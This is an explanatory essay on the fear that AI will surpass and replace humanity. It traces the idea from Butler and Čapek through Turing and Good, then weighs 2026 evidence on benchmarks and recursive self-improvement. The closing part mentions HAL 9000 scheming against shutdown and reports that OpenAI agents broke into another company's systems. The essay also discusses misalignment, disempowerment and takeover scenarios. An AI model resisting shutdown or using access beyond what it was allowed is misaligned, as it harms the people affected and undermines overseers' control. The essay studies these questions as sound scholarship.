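# The Fear That AI Will Surpass and Replace Humanity: The Arguments, Their Assumptions and the Public Debate

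## What the fear is and how old it is

The fear that artificial intelligence will surpass and replace humanity is the belief that people are building machines that will think better than they do, and that humans will then lose their place in the world, or their lives. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work for which people use their minds, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Most people encounter the belief as a warning from someone well known. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical blog post from Oxford University Press, collected several of these warnings. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who wrote that creating it might be the last thing humans ever do. The belief also circulates as a promise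 that people will copy themselves into computers, and that a digital life (a person, or a new being, that exists as running software) will be able to do everything that a life in a body can.

### Four outcomes and one argument

Public debate runs together four outcomes that could each happen without the others.

The fear is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Both are much broader than chess programs, which have outperformed people for decades without taking control of their lives. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so two people who disagree about whether it has arrived may agree on every fact about existing systems.

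People may lose control to AI systems, mostly agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The usual worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. If the loss of control is general and lasting, the result is disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to their societies. This could probably happen without misalignment, because people who gradually hand their decisions to obedient machines for convenience could end up about as powerless as if machines had conquered them.

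One fear is that humans may go extinct, meaning that everyone dies. This is a far stronger claim than that a catastrophe may happen, since a disaster that killed nine people in ten would still leave some 800 million alive.

The fear is that AI systems may replace humanity, which means taking the place in the world that humanity holds now, whether or not people survive. If people lived on as well-kept pets, they would have been replaced without dying out. Humanity would be extinct but not replaced if a machine killed everyone and then ran out of power.

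The argument that ties these outcomes together has four steps:

1. Machines surpass us.
2. They act against us, or without regard to us.
3. We cannot prevent it.
4. They, or digital copies of people, take our place.

The chain often comes with a separate claim, usually called successionism, that all this would be acceptable or even good. This is a value judgement, and no prediction about machines supports it by itself. Someone can expect replacement and dread it, or welcome the idea and think it will never happen.

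Rejecting one step of the argument does not always remove its conclusion. Even if machines can never really stand in for people, they might still surpass us, disregard us and prove impossible to stop, which is bad enough. Assuming that machines would never turn on anyone is also less reassuring than it seems, because the machines are kind in the oldest full version of the argument.

### Machines as a species

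Stories about artificial beings are nearly three thousand years old. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the golden handmaidens who help the god Hephaestus at his forge in the *Iliad*, and with Talos, a bronze giant who patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. The ancient machines are mostly ideal servants and soldiers. Medieval and later ones make people uneasy, as acts of hubris or as tricks, and frightened people often smash them. In one tale that spread after René Descartes died, the philosopher builds a clockwork copy of his daughter, who had died at five, and sailors find it in a box and throw it into the sea. The story is probably false, but it is an early example of someone hoping a machine could replace a particular person. Nobody in these older tales expects machines to replace humanity as a whole.

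That required somebody to think of machines as a lineage. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, marvelled at "machines making machines" in a novel of 1844, and Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, shows that writers combined the two ideas almost at once.

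*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English author Samuel Butler published in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, argues that human beings are making their own successors and will become the inferior race. Butler reasons that machines have developed at enormous speed, from the lever to the steamship, while animals and plants change slowly. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because useful designs get built again. He adds that engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will one day serve them as intellect has served us.

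Butler's prediction is surprisingly mild. Man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably live better than he does now, because machines will need him to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler saw the weakness in this. Machines will have a reason to treat man well only until they can reproduce by themselves, though he thought that was very remote. Yet he then calls for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. That last argument is a trap, because it counts any reluctance to smash a steam engine as evidence for his side. But it contains the serious idea that machines could keep people from turning back without force, because they are so useful.

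Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), through a fictional writer whose treatise persuades a country to destroy its machinery. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, this writer answers the objection that machines are not conscious. He replies that a visitor to the young earth would have seen a hot ball with a cooling crust and denied that consciousness could ever arise there. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check it while they still can. He also doubts that human moral influence would keep machines in order, and thinks it unsafe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". These doubts anticipate the worry about misalignment, though he does not explain what goals a machine would have or why.

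A later chapter, *The Machines*, gives a better argument for why nobody can turn back. Steam power has allowed populations to grow, so suddenly removing it would cause anarchy, as if the population had doubled with no increase in food. Bondage to machines also comes on too gradually for anyone to resist, and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. Butler's fictional writer presents this case for acquiescence fairly and at length. He answers it only by saying that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him as much as learning that his remote ancestors were not human would. Butler's readers in 1872 had been hearing for thirteen years that their own ancestors were not human, so Butler is mocking the writer, and the chapter never explains why anyone should mind being succeeded by machines.

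Butler also wrote the standard reply. A second Erewhonian author argues that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, so they are not a rival species. He describes a spade as a longer forearm and a train as a fast foot that five hundred passengers own together. Taylor and Dorin point out that Butler had made much the same argument in his own voice in another newspaper letter in 1865. He seems never to have decided between the two views. The limb theory also raises the worry that people whose machines do everything will degenerate in body.

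George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), a comic dialogue written near the end of her life, presents both sides. The narrator has just watched a machine at the Bank of England sort good coins from bad, and wonders whether "steely organisms" will supersede us. An optimistic friend, Trost, replies that machines are extensions of our limbs and depend on us, so when we cease, they cease. The narrator then takes up the condition that Butler had left open, asking why machines that need less and less tending should not eventually find their own materials, repair themselves and reproduce. Natural selection would then drive people out, and they would struggle to resist because idleness had made them feeble.

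Eliot's other, stranger addition is that humanity's successors feel nothing. They carry on every delicate operation of human life, including speeches and debates, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler's machines were at least serene. Anyone who welcomes replacement has to ask whether a world like Eliot's would contain anything of worth. Her narrator disowns the whole theory on the last page and remarks that nobody really believes it.

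### Comfort, revolt and inheritance

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where one global Machine meets every bodily need. They exchange ideas and grow physically weak. When the "mending apparatus" that repairs the Machine breaks down, the Machine fails, and the civilisation collapses because its people depend on it. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but he left out the idea that a race of machines would take over from humans.

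The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced open revolt in his play *R.U.R.* (published in 1920), which also gave English the word "robot". Taylor and Dorin's book chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the plot. A factory makes cheap artificial workers without feelings from living material. One of its scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise up. Human births have meanwhile collapsed, for reasons the play does not explain. The last people alive are besieged in the factory, and all they have to bargain with is the formula the robots need to make more of themselves. Taylor and Dorin note that Čapek is the only writer they cover who gives significant attention to the possibility that people might control how machines reproduce. Most of the others took machine evolution to be inevitable. The play therefore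 adds to the fear a reason for machines to act against us and a struggle over whether we can prevent it.

Cave and Dihal consider rebellion the most potent of all fears about AI. They explain it by a conflict between wanting a servant with a mind of its own, preferably a better one than ours, and wanting it to stay a servant. This explains well why the story appeals to audiences, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would resent its position. Even in Čapek's play, the robots are irritable because a scientist made them so.

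American pulp magazines then published stories covering most of the remaining combinations of human extinction, machine rule and machine survival. In their plots, these outcomes often occur separately.

| Story | What becomes of people | What becomes of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* (1929) | They die out once machines no longer need them | They design their own offspring and take over |
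| John W. Campbell, *The Last Evolution* (1932) | They perish when another species invades Earth | They redesign themselves, repel the invaders and outlive their makers |
| Laurence Manning, *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933) | They feed and improve machines while thinking themselves the masters | Robots from elsewhere find this belief funny |
| John W. Campbell, *The Machine* (1935) | A human-like race loses its intelligence under perfect care | The machine leaves, so that its wards can learn to live alone |
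| Robert Moore Williams, *Robots Return* (1938) | They die while fleeing a dying Earth | They settle another planet and forget who made them |
| Joseph E. Kelleam, *Rust* (1939) | They are already gone | They fail to build successors and corrode |
| Philip K. Dick, *Second Variety* (1953) | They lose control of weapons too dangerous to approach | They design ever more human-like killers |

The stories by Wright, Campbell and Dick add a new idea, that machines design their own successors. This removes humans from the process and speeds it up. Butler's machines improved because people kept improving them, and Eliot's because selection favoured some over others. Campbell's magazine story, published two decades before computers were powerful enough to cause concern, is also successionist. It presents the ending as a consolation, with its last two humans reflecting that machines will carry on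 evolution in "a better flesh".

In Anatoly Dneprov's slightly later story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor releases small metal-eating robots on a desert island to compete and evolve into better weapons. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a large crab finally kills him for the metal in his false teeth. Unlike Čapek's robots, which act against humans, the crab has no hostility toward him. The story is one of the clearest pictures in fiction of a machine acting without regard to us.

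### Turing, and the warnings since

With electronic computers, the discussion moved from magazines to newspapers. In October 1946, Viscount Mountbatten spoke of an "electronic brain" that might exercise choice and judgement. According to Oxford University Press, papers then predicted that the monster people controlled would come to control them, and that people would end up as "degenerate serfs". The machines behind these headlines were calculators by later standards, but the press found a pilot model of one nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

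Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, had thought harder about how such a machine might become intelligent. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything it had said, heard and done, so that it could look up similar situations and their outcomes. A schoolmaster who didn't know how it worked would teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain, and a random element would keep its lessons from rigidly determining its behaviour. (Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had sketched a learning machine of wheels and bands around 1867, but the paper stayed out of the scientific literature until 1994.) Turing left the consequences to the end of the talk. He thought that machine thinking, once started,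 would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other, so he expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

Turing joked about machines superseding us, and he opened the *Erewhon* passage with "let us assume, for the sake of argument", but it seems more natural to read him as being funny about something he thought possible. Oxford University Press presents him as a satirist mocking prophets of doom, citing his reference to Butler's satire and his remark that the pig or the rat might equally supersede us. But the two remarks come from different talks. The pig and the rat appear in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, another broadcast of 1951, where Turing went straight on to say that the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium;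 it was "remote but not astronomically remote", and could reasonably cause anxiety. Turing also gave the fear a mechanism, a machine that learns, where Butler had used an analogy with evolution.

Later public warnings came from well-known figures in science and technology. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, the supposed runaway growth that follows once AI systems improve AI systems, which the statistician I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from older weapons because their products can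 copy themselves. He wanted people to give up some lines of research, a more moderate form of Butler's war on the machines. Oxford University Press quotes his phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil" as an example of excess about AI, but in the essay Joy was speaking mainly of the destructive power that such technologies would give to malicious individuals. Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself at an increasing rate while slow biological evolution held people back.

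Butler had opened 151 years earlier with the same contrast between fast machines and slow animals. The fear of depending on machines has also persisted, as has the fear of their revolt since Čapek. These fears may have lasted because the early writers saw something true, or because people keep applying a good story to new machines. Taylor and Dorin caution that they searched mainly in English and that young white men wrote most of what they found, which may have tilted the record towards dystopia.

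The predicted dates have moved closer. The complacent voices in *Erewhon* put the revolution at least ten thousand years away, Eliot's narrator imagined a thinker who could see a thousand years ahead, Turing allowed up to a millennium, and Vinge predicted it within thirty years. The people giving the warning have also changed, from novelists to people who build or study computers. The idea of simulating a particular person in software came later too. Čapek's robots look like people, but none of these early plots depends on such a simulation.

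The larger change is that people can now test the first step, that machines surpass us. In a post published not long after November 2017, Oxford University Press judged that the time to plan for either dystopia or utopia was far off, if it ever came. It compared the fear of AI to the fear that astronauts might bring back diseases from other solar systems. Five years later the public was using chatbots that could hold a conversation on almost any subject and write working programs, and developers have since turned such models into agents. Trost's objection has held up rather better, because AI systems still run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. Anyone who predicts replacement has to explain how that dependence would end.

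## Will machines become more intelligent than people?

A machine can be superior to people in three senses, and public arguments tend to use one word for all of them. It can be better at set tasks, such as playing chess or solving an exam problem. It can be better at all intellectual work, which is called superintelligence. Or it can be more powerful, so that it prevails when its goals conflict with people's. Even among people, greater intelligence does not always bring greater power. Heads of government are seldom the best mathematicians in their countries, and their power comes from their office, their money and the people who carry out their orders.

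*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the reasoning of speakers on AI risk into chains of steps, records an inference from intelligence to power in six chains from four speakers. They argue that AI will overtake human intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people, and that people therefore cannot control it or contest its decisions. This reasoning leaves out what the machine owns, what it can reach and who would act for it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) draws the same inference in fewer steps. Its conclusion equates an IQ of over 1,000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, at which point humans become "computationally irrelevant". IQ scores can't support this, because they only rank people against other people. Someone who scores 140 does not solve twice as many problems as someone who scores 70. Computers also already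 do practically all of the world's arithmetic, but people still decide what to calculate.

A system that was better than people at all intellectual work would presumably be better at earning money, persuading people and finding flaws in software, which are ordinary ways to gain power. But this argument assumes the system is better at all intellectual work, and winning at set tasks doesn't establish that. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether machines that win at more and more tasks will become better at everything, and how quickly.

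### Good's argument

The classic reason to expect a quick transition comes from I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
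4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Many quotations stop there, including the one in organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings. Vinge's essay, reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also recommended building the machine, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

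A popular retelling in Gizmodo calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof". It is simple and elegant, but Good shows only that the machine could design better machines. He doesn't say how much better they would be or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, yet he claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*. His first premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, because people can usually improve a method that works, for instance by training the same kind of program better. The third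 is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

The jump to the last level depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued for ever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent, so machines would keep improving without becoming superintelligent.

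### How much each round adds

A toy model makes the disagreement precise. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is not 1, the total gain after n rounds is 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

| r | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
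| 0.8 | 1.3 | 45 | 49 | Levels off at 50 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 200 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 52 | 260 | 1,867 | Grows by ever larger steps |

Machines improve machines in every row of the table, but an explosion requires r to stay at or above 1 for a long time. Good's reasoning shows at most that r is above zero. The early rounds would not reveal which case applies, because the totals after two rounds are still close, at 18, 20 and 22.

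Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes a similar distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using the physics of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k further neutrons. Yudkowsky uses "fizzle" for a k below 1, "combustion" for a k slightly above 1 and "explosion" for a k far above 1. In Chicago, k was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If they had all arrived immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

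The toy model leaves out delay, so r alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first round takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If each takes 50% longer than the one before, the first ten rounds take about 113 years.

The model also leaves out the chips, electricity and experiments that each round of improvement uses up, and it treats r as fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a more realistic model. It combines the gain that AI gives to research with a "frontier hardness" that makes further progress less productive as capability advances, and with a delay before an improvement leads to better research. If a round depends on building a data centre, a more intelligent designer will not shorten it much.

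History gives good reasons to expect r to fall. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. A model published in 1960 fitted past growth in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

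The semiconductor example is less reassuring if AI systems can do the research, though. Chips kept improving at the same rate over those decades because companies kept adding researchers and money, and human researchers are slow and expensive to add. The supply of AI researchers would grow with the number of chips and the quality of the software, and it might grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's evidence shows that the rising difficulty lowers r, but not whether a growing supply of AI researchers would outweigh it.

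### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of general progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given rate of success. The tasks are mostly software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

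| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by less than half. The intervals are wide, so this one comparison is weak evidence. Still, a system that finishes half of its day-long jobs but can be trusted only with an hour's work has a mix of abilities that would be unusual in a human colleague.

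The measured rate of progress depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, because some older models scored lower on the new tasks and some recent ones scored higher. METR is now running out of tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the result depends heavily on how the evaluators detect and treat certain runs. This measure therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down over the summer.

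AI systems have made similar progress in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

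Success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss as book learning, because the test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that surrounds the model. With features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, it scored 99.9 per cent. The lower figure is the one to compare with other models, since the standard harness is the same for all of them. A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months is still remarkable.

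All of this is strong evidence that machines outperform people at a widening range of set tasks. The task that matters most for Good's argument is AI research.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published most of the figures. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent appeared. Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development reports that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to ratings made by Claude models. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

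These figures are less contradictory than they seem. Typing code was never the slowest part of research, and agents can lead a quarter of projects without leading the most important ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much AI raises people's productivity, and the estimates are smaller when the measure is closer to useful work. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gain at about four times, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. The last two figures are self-reports, which tend to be inaccurate.

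The same nine economists try to work out whether the loop is strong enough to run by itself, but they set a stricter condition than the toy model. In that model, with rounds of equal length, r = 1.2 gives exponential growth at a rate that settles near 20 per cent a round. The economists' "self-sustaining acceleration" requires the growth rate itself to rise while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

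Their condition for acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because algorithms have improved, and research effort has grown, roughly threefold each year. The second is how strongly a model's capability responds to better algorithms. They put this at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort rises when the models improve. For the product to exceed 1, this must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

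They estimate the actual figure roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If engineers are now four times as productive as they were then, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, they would have to be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently sustaining itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

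This is the best attempt so far to measure r, but it is fragile. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The observed 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, so the figure for the latest models could be well above that. The threshold depends on its inputs too. The paper uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, but lists a rival estimate of tenfold that counts the whole process of making a model. Using ten instead of three, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the observed 9 per cent. But research effort has probably also grown faster than the paper assumes, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

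A self-improvement loop could start and then stall. An estimated 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so a laboratory staffed by AI systems might spend much of its time waiting for chips. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the parts of the problem it is good at. But in a note for METR (2026), two of them add that they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

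Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) address a different question in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and reach a more dramatic result. They simulate an economy in which machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and higher output pays for still more research. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years of the full automation of software research. Claude leads a quarter of one company's projects under supervision, which is some way short of full automation.

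### Does intelligence come on one scale?

Many critics reject the question itself. They argue that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, so "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning for a system that proves theorems but fails at something a child can do. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) criticizes Chalmers for presenting his argument in a talk without defining any of its levels of AI. His paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, which leaves unclear what the comparison measures.

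Chalmers concedes that the choice of measure can decide the outcome, as the toy model shows. A score that grows by 20 per cent each round rises by a larger amount every time, while its logarithm rises by the same amount. The same machines therefore have r = 1.2 on the original scale and r = 1 on the logarithmic one. This is why it is close to meaningless to claim that a machine will be a certain number of times more intelligent than us.

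However, Chalmers restates the argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. His version needs one ability that can be used to increase itself and another that people care about and that improves along with the first. Programming might be the first ability, if better programmers can build systems that program even better. Anything that improves along with programming would then improve rapidly too. That might include scientific ability, but probably not happiness or wisdom. This version makes a weaker and more believable claim than Good's, and it predicts a machine whose abilities are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues also expect uneven progress, with rapid gains where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, and slower gains elsewhere.

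The objection seriously weakens the idea that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. It gives less reason to think that machines won't surpass people, because a machine could stay worse than us at some things and still be better at nearly everything that employers and governments pay for.

### Benchmarks, work and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in what AI systems can do, the spread of useful products, and changes in how people work, and they expect the last to take decades. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that there is no threshold of capability at which large effects suddenly follow.

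Part of their case is that benchmark problems differ from real work. A benchmark problem is clearly stated, and somebody already knows how to mark the answer. Real jobs involve finding out what the client wants, and mistakes can have serious consequences. METR's two time horizons support this argument, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent, and many employers would want reliability well above 80 per cent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in August 2026, describes a test that also supports it. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

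Two case studies are not many, and the word "yet" in that title implies that the finding may change. In Anthropic's own comparison of decisions in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the models of 2025. There is a gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and its performance at work in every year for which there is evidence, but both keep changing.

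There is better support for slow adoption. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor made the same case about programming, where the tools are strongest, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. There are also physical and political obstacles. Local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

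But Good's loop requires adoption only inside a few AI companies, not in hospitals, law firms or factories, and those few companies have adopted AI quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. If the loop is weak, "normal technology" is probably the right description of the next few decades. If it is strong, the economy could look quite normal until the machines reaching it were much more capable than the ones executives are now failing to get any use from. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about the spread of AI through the wider economy, so it can't settle whether the loop is weak or strong.

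### A sceptical audit, one year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis compared the predicted path from Good's intelligence explosion to superintelligence and disaster with the record up to November 2025, and found that no step had been confirmed. He argued that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, that humans had thought of every major breakthrough, and that progress had followed smooth curves. He added that rising research spending was producing smaller and smaller gains.

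His main finding still holds. Nobody has observed a self-sustaining loop, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is consistent with that. But his supporting evidence was weaker than it looked, even at the time. He calculated the smooth curve in his paper from the growth in computing power, not from measured performance, and his formula assumes smooth improvement, so the curve could not have shown a bend. As evidence of diminishing returns he used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't go above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

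As of 2026, his description of current models as "narrow" is out of date, as is his view of AI research as human work done with passive tools. Agents now write most of one leading company's code and have beaten previous human results on some optimisation problems. The lack of an intelligence explosion over sixty years was never strong evidence against Good's claim, because machines could not do any AI research for nearly all of that time. A fair test has been possible for perhaps two years.

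### When it might happen

Two of the early forecasts have proved wrong. The machine Good expected in the twentieth century was not built, and the singularity Yudkowsky predicted by 2021 did not come. He had made that prediction in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI both run to 2030, so they could still prove right. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

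Current forecasts differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the late end of the range. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

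The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Clark's system only has to be good at AI research. Both forecasts could be right if progress is uneven, so that machines can build their successors in 2028 but still can't match a good barrister in 2045. Anyone who believes in a strong loop will find that combination odd, since nearly two decades of machines designing better machines should be enough to close the gap.

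The forecasters also disagree about the loop. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms together) would triple its pace by 2029. Clark can see data that outsiders can't, but he works for a company whose value depends on the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

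## Why would a superior machine act against people?

A machine that beats people at all intellectual work could still do exactly what they ask. Anyone who argues that it would act against them therefore has to explain why, and the public debate offers three explanations. The machine might hate us or want to rule. It might belong to a fitter species that displaces ours. Or it might have a harmless goal that people get in the way of. Speakers often mix these explanations together, and critics often refute only the least plausible one.

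### Resentment, fear and the wish to rule

In fiction the machine usually has a recognisable motive. The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* despise their masters, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, schemes against the crew when they plan to shut it down. Journalists also draw on such stories. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, the Associated Press invoked the director of *The Terminator*, remarking that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us" (quoted in Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*).

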